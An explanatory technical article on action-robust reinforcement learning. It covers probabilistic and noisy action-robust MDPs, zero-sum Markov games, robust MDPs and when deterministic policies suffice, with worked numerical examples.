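# Action-robust Markov decision processes with probabilistic and noisy adversaries

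## Decision processes, games and disturbed actions

An action-robust Markov decision process models decision-making over time when the action an agent chooses is not always the action that takes effect. Within a limit, an adversary interferes with the agent's actions in whatever way most reduces its reward, and the agent looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward despite this interference. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduced the model for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from the rewards its actions bring. In one version of the model the adversary occasionally replaces the agent's action, and in the other it alters every action somewhat. Both versions build on older theory about decisions, games and unreliable models.

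### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities. At each step the agent sees the current state s and picks an action a. It receives a reward r(s, a), and the process moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The model dates from the late 1940s and 1950s, when operations researchers used it for problems such as managing inventories, according to Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

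A policy is a rule for picking actions. A deterministic policy fixes one action per state, while a stochastic policy draws the action from a probability distribution that depends on the state. Because the process can run forever, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The value of a state s under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected total of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the same expected total for an agent that starts in s, takes action a first, and then follows π.

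The best achievable values satisfy the Bellman equation, one line for every state:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over next states s′. The bracket is the optimal Q-function. In words, a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. The equation has exactly one solution. Feed any two guesses at the values through the right-hand side, and the largest gap between them shrinks by at least the factor γ, so repeated application drives every guess to the same place. Taking the maximising action in each state then gives an optimal policy. That policy is deterministic, since an average over several actions can never beat the best of them.

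Grand-Clément's first example shows the arithmetic. There are three states: start, good and bad. From start, the action "left" leads to good with probability 0.8 and to bad with probability 0.2, and the action "right" has these odds reversed. From good and bad the process always returns to start. Leaving good pays 1 and nothing else pays anything. With γ = 0.9, an agent that always goes left has

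V(start) = 0.9 × 0.8 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 3.79,

and so V(good) = 1 + 0.9 × 3.79 ≈ 4.41 and V(bad) ≈ 3.41. Going right once and left ever after is worth Q(start, right) = 0.9 × (0.2 × 4.41 + 0.8 × 3.41) ≈ 3.25. That is less than 3.79, so the values satisfy the Bellman equation and going left is optimal.

### Policy iteration and actor-critic learning

When there are too many states to guess the optimal policy and check it, policy iteration can find it by alternating between evaluation and improvement. Evaluation computes the value of a fixed policy. Because the policy is fixed, the maximum drops out of the Bellman equation, leaving a system of linear equations, one per state, whose solution is the policy's value. Improvement uses these values to compute Q-values and switches the policy in every state to the action with the highest Q-value. The policy is optimal when no switch improves it.

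If the algorithm starts the three-state example with the wrong policy, always going right, evaluation gives V(start) ≈ 0.95, V(good) ≈ 1.85 and V(bad) ≈ 0.85. The Q-value of left at the start is then about 1.49, against 0.95 for right, so the policy switches to left. Evaluating the new policy gives V(start) ≈ 3.79, no further switch helps, and the algorithm stops. In general, each round multiplies the distance to the optimal values by at most γ.

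A robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously, so no table can list them all. Actor-critic methods keep the two operations of policy iteration but use a neural network for each. The critic estimates the Q-function of the current policy from recorded transitions. The actor outputs an action for each state, and training adjusts its parameters in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. Updates alternate between the two networks without training either to convergence. Because actor-critic methods share the structure of policy iteration, Tessler and colleagues develop their theory for policy iteration even though their robot experiments use an actor-critic method (DDPG). They acknowledge that the convergence proofs no longer apply once networks replace exact tables, which makes the method a heuristic.

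### Zero-sum Markov games

In a zero-sum Markov game, two players act in every state, and the reward and next state depend on both actions. The agent tries to maximize the total discounted reward and the adversary tries to minimize it, so any gain for one is an equal loss for the other.

What the agent can secure depends at first sight on who commits first. Suppose the agent announces a policy π and the adversary then picks the reply π̄ that hurts most. The best the agent can do is the max-min value,

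max over π of min over π̄ of V^{π, π̄}(s).

If the adversary has to announce its policy first, the result is the min-max value. This is never smaller than the max-min value, because the agent does at least as well when it replies to the adversary's known policy as when the adversary replies to the agent's.

With deterministic policies, the gap can be as wide as the game allows. Suppose the adversary in the three-state example decides at the start whether left or right leads to good. If the agent commits first, the adversary makes the other action lead to good, so the agent reaches good with probability 0. If the adversary commits first, the agent chooses the action that leads to good and reaches it with probability 1. The gap disappears when both players can randomize. An agent that chooses left or right with equal probability reaches good with probability 1/2 whatever the adversary does,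 and an adversary that randomizes equally limits the agent to 1/2 whatever the agent does.

When the two values coincide, the order of commitment no longer matters, and their common value is called the value of the game. The players then have a pair of policies that form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone. Shapley proved the first results of this kind for Markov games in 1953, and Maitra and Parthasarathy extended them in 1970 to compact sets of actions, such as the bounded range of forces that a motor can apply. These results guarantee an equilibrium in stochastic policies, but the coin-tossing example shows that the guarantee can fail if policies must be deterministic. This matters in practice because some deep learning methods, such as DDPG, train only deterministic policies.

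### Robust MDPs

So far, the transition probabilities have been assumed known. In practice, they usually come from a simulator or from estimates based on limited data. A policy's value depends on them in a complicated way, so a policy that is optimal for the assumed probabilities may do badly if the true ones are only slightly different. A robust MDP replaces the single model with an uncertainty set, which contains all the models the designer considers plausible. For example, the set might allow each probability to differ from its estimate by up to 0.05, or by more where there is less data. The agent then maximises its value under the worst model in the set.

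In the three-state example, suppose that left leads to good with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and that right still has the reverse probabilities. Left remains the best choice and guarantees the agent 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.19 ≈ 2.84. If the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, neither action alone guarantees anything, but choosing between them by a coin toss at every visit guarantees about 2.37.

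The best policy depends on the shape of the set as well as its size. Grand-Clément considers the case where the unknown probability is either 0 or 1 and never changes. The agent can then choose a road by tossing a coin once, see which road leads to the good state, and take that road from then on. This policy has a value of about 4.29, and the best policy therefore needs memory. If the set also includes the values in between, memory no longer gives an advantage, because both roads might lead to the good state half the time, which would leave the agent nothing to learn.

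For an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case value of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Grand-Clément proves this by using the uncertainty set to encode the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a graph has a round trip that passes through every point exactly once.

The standard remedy is to assume rectangularity, which means that the uncertainty set is a product of smaller sets, one for the transitions out of each state, so the worst case can be chosen separately for each state. This restores a Bellman equation, with a minimum over models inside the maximum over the agent's choices. If the set is also convex (it contains every mixture of its members) and compact, the max-min and min-max values are equal and the agent needs no memory, though it may still need to randomise. As Xu, Liu and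 colleagues explain in their survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), deterministic policies are sufficient under a stricter form of rectangularity, in which the worst case is chosen separately for each pair of state and action.

Rectangular uncertainty sets can include unrealistic models. A vehicle has the same mass on every stretch of road, so the models generated by its possible masses do not form a rectangular set. A rectangular set that covers them also contains models in which the vehicle is heavy uphill and light on ice. A policy that guards against these models may be more cautious than the real uncertainty warrants.

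A rectangular robust MDP is nearly a zero-sum Markov game in which the adversary picks the transition probabilities. Satia and Lave noted this connection in 1973, in the first paper on robust MDPs. One difference is that the adversary of a robust MDP picks a model once, while a player in a game moves at every step. For convex, compact, rectangular uncertainty sets and discounted rewards, this difference does not affect the optimal value, because the adversary gains nothing by changing the model between steps.

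### Moving the uncertainty into the action

Tessler and colleagues saw two practical difficulties with robust MDPs. The first is choosing the uncertainty set. A problem with 1,000 states and 10 actions has ten million transition probabilities, and the designer must specify how far each may vary and which may vary together. The second is using such a set with neural networks. Most of the theory covers problems small enough for a table, with an extension to values that are linear in a list of features, and it was unclear whether or how it would apply to nonlinear approximators. Deep learning researchers had obtained robust behaviour in experiments, but their methods needed a simulator whose workings they could control and had no guarantees.

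They propose to keep the model fixed and make the action uncertain. The agent's policy outputs a chosen action, but the environment receives an executed action, which may differ. Instead of describing a set of models, the designer sets only the adversary's strength, a number α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the problem is an ordinary MDP. They acknowledge that this simplicity is also a limitation, because an adversary that can act only through the agent's actions cannot reproduce every kind of model error.

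Differences between chosen and executed actions are common. If someone shoves a walking robot, the forces on its body briefly differ from those its controller commanded. A motor may be noisy or too weak to deliver the requested torque, or it may fail. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a non-robotic example, a system that recommends medication to a patient who may refuse it, forget a dose or take too much. Some apparent model errors also fit this description, since a robot heavier than its designers assumed moves much as if something were steadily pushing against it.

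The adversary represents uncertainty about these disturbances, none of which is intended to harm the agent. If their probabilities were known, no adversary would be needed. For example, a motor that fails at random one time in twenty just changes the transition probabilities, and ordinary policy iteration can handle the result. When the probabilities are unknown, a policy that secures a certain reward against the worst disturbance of a given strength secures at least that much against every other disturbance of that strength, whether it comes from a careless bystander or a worn gearbox.

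Before action-robust MDPs, engineers in robust control had long computed controllers for the worst perturbation within given bounds, using linear or quadratic programs or a search through the possible sequences of events. The closest predecessor in reinforcement learning is robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues published in 2017. It trains the agent alongside an adversary that applies destabilising forces to the system.

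In the probabilistic action-robust MDP (PR-MDP), the executed action is the adversary's with probability α and the agent's otherwise, which resembles an occasional violent push. In the noisy action-robust MDP (NR-MDP), the executed action is always (1 − α) times the agent's action plus α times the adversary's, which is more like the steady drag of unexpected weight.

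## When an adversary replaces the action with a fixed probability

A PR-MDP has the same states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor as an ordinary MDP. In every state s the agent's policy π supplies one action and the adversary's policy π̄ supplies another from the same set, and a biased coin picks the adversary's with probability α. Tessler and colleagues express this as a mixture policy,

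π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) · π(a | s) + α · π̄(a | s),

which is the probability that a is the executed action in state s.

The value of an agent's policy π is the expected discounted reward of the mixture when the adversary's policy is the most damaging one possible:

V^π(s) = min over π̄ of E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + … ],

where s₀ = s and each action comes from π_mix. An optimal policy for the PR-MDP maximises this worst-case value. At α = 1 the agent's policy makes no difference at all, so the interesting cases have α below 1.

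The adversary takes over each step independently with probability α, so even a small α makes interference likely over many steps. At α = 0.1, the adversary acts at least once in ten steps with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. It rarely keeps control for long, because the probability that it acts on three given steps in a row is only 0.001. The model therefore fits isolated shoves better than a motor that breaks and stays broken.

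The adversary has the same actions as the agent, so it can copy the agent's action. If it does so half the time, the effect is the same as halving the probability that it takes control. Liu and colleagues therefore describe the optimal policy as one that guards against an adversary who takes control with probability at most α. A guarantee computed for α = 0.1 also holds for α = 0.05, although another policy may do better at 0.05.

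### The optimality equation

Tessler and colleagues solve the problem by treating it as a zero-sum Markov game. Suppose that in state s the agent offers action a and the adversary offers b. Averaging over the coin toss, the expected reward is

(1 − α) · r(s, a) + α · r(s, b),

and the probability of moving to s′ is

(1 − α) · P(s′ | s, a) + α · P(s′ | s, b).

In a zero-sum game, the value of a state is the max-min of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. To shorten this, write

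Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′).

This is the value of executing a now and then continuing with the adversary still present. Substituting the two averages into the game's equation and collecting terms gives

V(s) = max over a of min over b of [ (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · Q(s, b) ].

The agent's action appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second. Whatever a is, the adversary does best to minimise Q(s, b), and whatever b is, the agent does best to maximise Q(s, a). The equation therefore splits:

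V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b).

Putting the minimum outside the maximum would have led to the same line. Randomising would not have helped either player, just as it does not help in an ordinary MDP. (One line of Tessler and colleagues' proof omits the γ, a misprint that does not affect the result.)

The split equation has exactly one solution, as the ordinary Bellman equation does. The same argument applies because minima and weighted averages, like maxima, do not widen the gap between two guesses.

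We can check this on the three-state example, where the action "left" leads from the start to the good state with probability 0.8 and "right" with probability 0.2. At α = 0.1, the agent chooses left and the adversary chooses right, so they reach the good state with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The value of the start state is then 0.9 × 0.74 / 0.19 ≈ 3.51, compared with 3.79 without the adversary. The Q-values are about 3.56 for left and 3.02 for right, and their weighted average, 0.9 × 3.56 + 0.1 × 3.02, is also about 3.51.

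### Why deterministic policies are enough

The split shows that order does not matter within a single step. It remains to show the same for whole policies. Call the solution of the equation V*, and let the agent take the maximising action in every state. With this policy fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP in which it wants as little reward as possible. The Bellman equation of that MDP is

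V(s) = (1 − α) · Q(s, π(s)) + α · min over b of Q(s, b).

V* is the only solution to this equation, so it is exactly the value the agent secures against the worst adversary. Memory would not help the adversary, because an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

If the adversary instead takes the minimising action in every state, the same argument shows that no policy of the agent earns more than V*. The max-min value is therefore at least V* and the min-max value is at most V*. Since the min-max value is never below the max-min value, both equal V*. Both players can achieve this value with deterministic policies.

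This is Proposition 1 of Tessler and colleagues. Their own proof starts from the theorem that the game has an equilibrium in stochastic policies, then uses the split to show that the agent does not need to randomise. They assume finitely many states, a compact set of actions, and rewards and transitions that vary continuously with the action, so a best and a worst action exist.

Liu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for problems that end after a fixed number of steps H. They set the value after step H to zero and solve the equation backwards from the last step to the first. The best action can depend on the number of steps remaining as well as the state, but it is still chosen deterministically.

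DDPG's restriction to deterministic policies therefore costs nothing in a PR-MDP.

### A coin toss decides who moves

This is possible because only one player's choice reaches the environment in a PR-MDP. The other is discarded, so neither player has to guess how the two choices will combine. In the earlier game, where the adversary decided which way led to the good state, the outcome depended on the combination of both choices.

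A game is turn-based when each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses the action there. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, contrast such games with Shapley's original model, in which both players move simultaneously. They show that in discounted turn-based games, each player has an optimal strategy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

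A PR-MDP becomes a turn-based game if the state also records who won the coin toss. Each state s then splits into two copies, one controlled by the agent and one by the adversary. The value of the agent's copy is the maximum of Q(s, a) over actions, and the value of the adversary's copy is the minimum. Before the toss, the value of the state is the average of the two with weights 1 − α and α, which is the optimality equation again. The agent knows who won when it acts in the turn-based game, but in the PR-MDP it must choose before it knows. This doesn't change the optimal value, because the agent's choice is discarded if it loses the toss.

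Other papers study games of this sort. *Random-Turn Hex and other selection games* covers versions of games such as Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides, in which a coin toss before each move decides who makes it. Both players have deterministic optimal strategies, and neither gains by knowing the other's strategy. *Infinite-Duration Poorman-Bidding Games* (2018) studies infinitely long games on graphs, in which one player makes each move with probability r and the other with probability 1 − r. There too, optimal strategies depend only on the current position.

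Without discounting, the value of such games can be difficult to define because play may never end. In the biased tug-of-war of *Exponential Absolute Minimizing extension and biased infinity Laplacian* (2025), the players move a token around a graph until it reaches a terminal point, where one pays the other. The token might never reach one, so the definition of the game's value has to include a penalty for a player who fails to end the game. The PR-MDP avoids this difficulty because, with γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the total discounted reward is finite however long play continues.

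Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, arrived at the same combination of maximum and minimum from a different problem. They wanted to protect systems such as power grids and traffic networks, where an attack or failure may occasionally take control away from the operator. They interpreted the equation as expressing uncertainty about who will be in control in the next state, and used it to learn robust policies from experience. Their general model is broader than the PR-MDP because it allows any set of controllers, each with its own probability of being in control, and a controller may act randomly instead of trying to do harm.

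### Robustness comes from later states

The agent's part of the optimality equation is simply the maximum of Q(s, a), with no α inside it. For a given set of later values, the agent picks its current action just as it would if nothing could disturb that action. To see why, compare the values of choosing different actions, allowing for the chance that they do not take effect. Choosing a is worth

(1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · min over b of Q(s, b).

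The second term is the same for every a, so the agent cannot reduce the adversary's damage by choosing a more cautious action in the same state. As long as α is below 1, the actions are ranked by their Q-values.

The adversary therefore lowers the value of a one-step problem but does not change the agent's best action. If one action gives a reward of 10 and another gives −100, the agent should choose the first, whether α is 0.01 or 0.9.

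In longer problems, α changes the Q-values through V(s′). The agent has reason to avoid states in which one wrong action is disastrous, because they lose more value than states in which every action is tolerable.

In one example, a walker first chooses between a ledge and flat ground, then takes one more step, which ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted.

| Second state | Best action | Worst action | Value at strength α | Value at α = 0.1 |
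|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | forward, pays 10 | step off, pays −100 | 10 − 110α | −1 |
| Flat ground | forward, pays 8 | stay, pays 0 | 8 − 8α | 7.2 |

With no adversary, the walker takes the ledge and earns 10. At α = 0.1 the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1 and the flat ground 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2. The agent therefore chooses the flat ground. The adversary, if it wins the first toss, sends the walker to the ledge. The start is worth

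0.9 × 7.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 6.38.

An agent that followed the ordinary optimal policy and always headed for the ledge would get −1. When nothing disturbs the agent, however, the robust policy earns only 8, while the ordinary policy earns 10.

The agent's best choice changes where the two values are equal: 10 − 110α = 8 − 8α, so α = 2/102, or about 0.02. Below that point, the extra 2 for crossing the ledge outweighs the risk of falling. The adversary's best first move changes at the same point, because it also has to consider how likely it is to get the next move. At α = 0.01, the ledge is worth 8.9 and the flat ground 7.92, so an adversary that wins the first toss diverts the walker to the flat ground.

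A walker already on the ledge steps forward at every α below 1. The robust policy changes only whether the walker goes onto the ledge.

### Planning around one's own exploration

The adversary can make even a small α harmful, because every replacement is as bad as possible. A milder problem arises when an agent replaces its own actions at random, as it often does while learning, when it has to try actions that do not look best. Under ε-greedy exploration, a common scheme, the agent takes a uniformly random action with a small probability ε and the best-looking action otherwise. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the optimal Q-function from experience, ignores this randomness when it estimates future rewards. If the shortest path runs along a cliff, the agent learns to prefer that path, and its random actions keep sending it over the edge.

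Shani, Efroni and Mannor (2018), in *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited*, instead looked for the policy that is best given that exploration will interrupt it. Efroni and Mannor are also co-authors of the PR-MDP. The two mixture policies have the same form, but in exploration-conscious learning a known policy π₀, such as a uniform choice among all actions, takes the adversary's place. The optimality equation becomes

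V(s) = (1 − α) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α · Σ π₀(b | s) · Q(s, b),

with an average where the PR-MDP has a minimum. Because π₀ does not respond to the agent, there is no game to solve. The random replacements can simply go into the rewards and transition probabilities of an ordinary MDP, which Shani and colleagues call the surrogate MDP.

Suppose the walker's replacement actions are uniformly random. At α = 0.1, the ledge is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−45) = 4.5, since a random action there yields −45 on average, and the flat ground is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 4 = 7.6. The walker still prefers the flat ground, and the start is worth about 7.45. The walker now switches from the ledge to the flat ground at α = 2/51 (about 0.04), twice the adversarial threshold. With only two actions, a random replacement picks the better one half the time, so it does half the damage. With more actions, the difference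 can be much larger. If only one action in a hundred leads off the ledge, a random replacement picks it 1% of the time, while an adversary always picks it.

Shani and colleagues proved that a policy computed in this way does at least as well when the agent explores less than planned. The walker who chose the flat ground earns about 7.45 while exploring and 8 once exploration stops. A PR-MDP has the same property because its guarantee covers every smaller α. This property does not carry over to agents that explore by adding Gaussian noise to their actions. Shani and colleagues showed that reducing this noise can lower the reward of a policy designed for more noise.

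Their experiments included five Atari video games, which they picked because one wrong action can end an episode. The baseline was Double DQN, a version of Q-learning with neural networks. The best method differed only in storing the action the agent had chosen instead of the action the game received, so exploration looks like randomness in the game. With α = 0.01 in training and 0.001 in testing, this change raised the average test score from 9,049 to 12,846 in Riverraid and from 1,720 to 2,686 in Frostbite. In Breakout, the baseline scored 402 and the modified method scored 392, a difference within the margin of error.

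In tests on simulated robots with Gaussian exploration, similar changes to DDPG raised the test score of HalfCheetah, a running robot, from 2,729 to 4,579. The score of Hopper, a one-legged robot, changed little, from 3,099 to 3,037. These results come from random replacement with little or no exploration left at test time, and they do not measure protection against an adversary.

### A strength that varies from state to state

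A single α treats every state as equally exposed. Tessler and colleagues mention that α could instead depend on the state, and Klima and colleagues allow this in their general model, though both use a constant in their algorithms. The equation needs only a small change:

V(s) = (1 − α(s)) · max over a of Q(s, a) + α(s) · min over b of Q(s, b).

When α varies by state, the problem still splits state by state, so deterministic policies are still enough and the order of commitment still does not matter. The agent still picks its current action as if nothing could disturb it, but it may now prefer a dangerous state with reliable control to a safe one with poor control. Suppose a handrail reduces α on the ledge to 0.01, while it stays at 0.1 elsewhere. The ledge is then worth 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, against 7.2 for the flat ground. The walker therefore chooses the ledge, and the start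 is worth 0.9 × 8.9 + 0.1 × 7.2 = 8.73.

If α depended on the action as well, the agent would have an immediate reason to be careful. Suppose that running along the ledge gives a reward of 10 and has a 0.1 chance of replacement, while crawling gives 9 and has a 0.01 chance. The expected reward is −1 for running and 0.99 × 9 − 1 = 7.91 for crawling, so the walker should crawl. Neither a constant α nor one that varies only by state can produce this caution.

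Shani and colleagues tested a state-dependent strength in the milder setting of random exploration. They measured how exposed a state is by L(s), the value an agent loses by taking one action from π₀ and acting optimally afterwards. For the walker with uniformly random actions, this loss is 55 on the ledge, 4 on the flat ground and 1 at the start. Even an exactly computed exploration-conscious policy can fall short of the undisturbed optimum when the agent explores while following it. With a constant α, the shortfall is at most α · L / (1 − γ), where L is the largest loss in any state. If α varies by state, the bound depends on the largest product α(s) · L(s), so a designer can allow plenty of exploration as long as it is rare in states where L(s) is large.

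Shani and colleagues tested the algorithms in a maze with a cliff and a narrow passage between its two sides. The agent received 1 for reaching the goal on the far side and −1 for falling, and it needed a lot of exploration to find the way through. With α = 0.3 everywhere, the passage was so dangerous that the best policy was to stay on the near side, where a few squares gave a tiny reward. They then lowered α to 0.1 in the passage and the two states around it, keeping it at 0.3 elsewhere. This improved the exploration-conscious algorithms but not ordinary Q-learning.

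This requires more knowledge than using a single α. Shani and colleagues knew where the dangerous passage was before training began. A designer without that knowledge would have to estimate a separate strength for each state, which gives up some of the simplicity that made action robustness attractive.

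## When an adversary adds bounded noise to every action

In an NR-MDP the adversary acts at every step, but only a little. The agent chooses an action a, the adversary chooses an action b from the same set, and the environment executes the blend

(1 − α) · a + α · b.

If the policies are stochastic, each player draws its action independently and the environment blends the two actions. A policy's value is again its reward against the most damaging adversary.

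The environment must be able to carry out the blended action, so Tessler and colleagues require a convex action set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. A motor that accepts any torque between −1 and 1 meets this condition. A choice between "left" and "right" does not, and neither does a motor that is either off or running at 0.4 or more, because a blend of 90% 0.4 and 10% 0 is 0.36, which the motor cannot produce. A PR-MDP does not need a convex action set because it always executes one of the two actions unaltered.

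The NR-MDP is also a zero-sum Markov game. Its rewards and transition probabilities are those of the blended action, r(s, (1 − α)a + αb) and P(s′ | s, (1 − α)a + αb). With Q(s, x) defined as before, the agent wants to make

Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb)

large and the adversary wants to make it small. Unlike in a PR-MDP, the two actions sit inside the same Q-value, so the most damaging b may depend on a.

### Blending compared with adding

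*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines an action-adversarial MDP, in which the adversary adds a perturbation δ directly to the agent's action a, so the executed action is a + δ. Each coordinate of δ can be at most ε in absolute value. In the experiments, every action coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and ε is 0.15 for Ant (a four-legged robot with eight motors), 0.2 for most other tasks and 0.3 for a lunar lander. The bound applies to each motor separately, so the adversary can change the commands to all eight of Ant's motors by 0.15 at once.

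The blended action can also be written as the chosen action plus a shift, α(b − a). The adversary's range of shifts then depends on what the agent chose:

| Chosen action | Shift when blending, α = 0.1 | Executed action when blending | Executed action with added noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 to 0 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 to 0.05 | 0.35 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
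| −1 | 0 to 0.2 | −1 to −0.8 | −1.1 to −0.9 |

The range is 0.2 wide in every row, but its centre is 0.9a for blending and a for added noise. Blending is the same as weakening the agent's action by a tenth and then adding noise of up to 0.1. Even an adversary that always plays 0 does some harm, because the agent then gets only 90% of the torque it requests, as it would from a worn motor.

Added noise can push an action outside the action set, as the first and last rows show, whereas a blended action always stays inside it. The definition a + δ does not specify what happens to an action outside the set. If the environment accepts it, the two forms are equivalent after rescaling. Added noise of size ε on [−1, 1] is an NR-MDP on the wider set [−1 − ε, 1 + ε] with α = ε / (1 + ε), so ε = 0.2 gives α = 1/6. If the environment instead clips the action to the limit, added noise is milder than blending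 at the edges of the set. From a = 1 and with ε = 0.1, the adversary can only lower the executed action to 0.9, while blending with α = 0.1 lets it reach 0.8.

### When one fixed action is not enough

Tessler and colleagues prove that an NR-MDP may have no deterministic optimal policy (their Proposition 4). Their example has a single state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward equal to the square of the executed action, so the reward grows as the executed action moves away from 0 in either direction. Since the state never changes, solving one step is enough; discounting multiplies every result by 1 / (1 − γ).

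Suppose α = 0.1 and the agent commits to one action. By symmetry, we can assume a ≥ 0. The adversary pushes the other way with b = −1, which reduces the executed action to 0.9a − 0.1. (If a is below 1/9, a weaker push reduces the executed action to exactly 0.) The agent's best choice is a = 1, which makes the executed action 0.8 and guarantees a reward of 0.8² = 0.64.

Now let the agent toss a fair coin between −1 and 1. Against an adversary's action b, the expected reward is

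½ · (0.9 + 0.1b)² + ½ · (−0.9 + 0.1b)² = 0.81 + 0.01b².

The terms linear in b cancel because they have opposite signs on the two sides of the coin. The remaining expression is smallest at b = 0, so the coin guarantees 0.81. No policy can guarantee more, because an adversary that plays 0 limits every policy to (0.9a)² ≤ 0.81.

The example also shows why max-min and min-max differ for deterministic policies. If the agent commits first, it gets 0.64. If the adversary commits first to some b, the agent pushes in the same direction and gets (0.9 + 0.1|b|)², which is at least 0.81. The adversary does best to commit to 0, so the min-max value is 0.81. For general α the two values are:

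| α | Agent commits first: (1 − 2α)², or 0 if α > 0.5 | Adversary commits first: (1 − α)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.81 | 0.9025 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The gap is close to 2α when α is small, so even a weak adversary can produce one. With stochastic policies the gap is zero, by the general theorem for Markov games.

Added noise leads to the same difficulty. With ε = 0.1 and clipping, a fixed action guarantees 0.9² = 0.81. Choosing between the two opposite actions with a fair coin guarantees 0.905, because the adversary can weaken only one of them and clipping leaves the other unchanged.

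How much a deterministic policy loses depends on the shape of the reward. If the reward in the example is reversed to −x² for an executed action x, the agent should keep still. Choosing 0 guarantees at least −0.01, and randomising cannot improve on this. Because the reward is now concave, replacing a random action with its average never lowers the expected reward, whatever the adversary does. The adversary, however, needs to randomise. If it announced a fixed push, the agent could cancel it and lose nothing, so the deterministic max-min and min-max values still differ, at −0.01 and 0.

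In longer problems the Q-function replaces the reward, and its shape is rarely known in advance. *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control* (2024) gives a general condition for a related problem in which nature chooses a probability distribution for the noise at the same time as the controller draws its action. The controller has a non-randomised optimal policy if, at every stage and in every state, some best distribution over actions puts all its weight on a single action. *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2024) reports that Li and Shapiro linked the existence of such policies to saddle points (equilibria of a zero-sum game).

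The possible need to randomise also complicates algorithms, because the improvement step of policy iteration has to solve a small max-min problem instead of a plain maximisation. Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, cite this result to explain why training deterministic policies directly is suboptimal for NR-MDPs, and they search for random policies instead.

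### Whether the adversary sees the drawn action

The coin helps only because the adversary has to choose b before it knows how the coin fell. Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Learning of Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control in Continuous State Spaces*, separate two kinds of adversary on this point. A current-action-unaware adversary knows the agent's policy and the state, but not the action the agent has just drawn. A current-action-aware adversary knows the action as well. In an NR-MDP with an unaware adversary, the optimality equation is

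V(s) = max over p of min over b of E[ Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb) ],

where p is a probability distribution over actions and the expectation is over an action a drawn from p. With an aware adversary it becomes

V(s) = max over a of min over b of Q(s, (1 − α)a + αb).

The second equation has no distribution over actions because randomizing would not help the agent. The adversary responds to each drawn action separately, so a random choice guarantees only the average of what the individual actions guarantee, which cannot exceed the best of them. In the example, an adversary that sees the drawn action responds to 1 with −1 and to −1 with 1. The executed action is then 0.8 or −0.8, so flipping the coin guarantees 0.64 instead of 0.81, no better than always choosing 1.

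This second game is turn-based, because each step can be split into two moves. The agent takes action a in state s, and the adversary then moves in an intermediate state that records both s and a. Grand-Clément uses this construction for robust MDPs in which the adversary picks transition probabilities separately for each state and action. Each step now takes two moves, so the discount factor per move is √γ. As in other discounted turn-based games, deterministic policies are enough. The order of commitment also no longer matters, provided that an adversary who commits first may announce a rule for responding to the agent's action instead of a single action. For example, the rule "push against whatever the agent does" holds the agent to 0.64.

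Tessler and colleagues' adversary is unaware, since its policy depends only on the state. Nie and colleagues' definition also makes the adversary unaware, because it averages over the agent's actions before taking the minimum over δ. But their algorithm for stochastic policies computes the worst perturbation for each sampled action, as an aware adversary would. Their proof that policy iteration finds an optimal policy also replaces a max-min over single actions with a min-max without justifying the exchange. The exchange is not valid in general, since for the squared reward with ε = 0.1, the max-min is 0.81 and the min-max is 1.

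The distinction does not matter for a deterministic policy, because an adversary that knows the policy and the state also knows the action. It does not matter for any policy in a PR-MDP either, because the adversary's best action there does not depend on the agent's.

### Which disturbances react to the action

The choice of adversary depends on whether the disturbance can respond to the action within the same step. Wang and colleagues recommend the aware adversary when the uncertainty comes from the system's own reaction to the control, and name portfolio management as an important case. They recommend the unaware adversary for noise from outside the system. In a factory that makes goods to order, for instance, the time until the next order does not depend on how fast the factory is working on the current job, so planning as if it did would be too cautious. The unaware adversary is weaker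 and leads to less conservative policies, though these can be harder to compute and learn.

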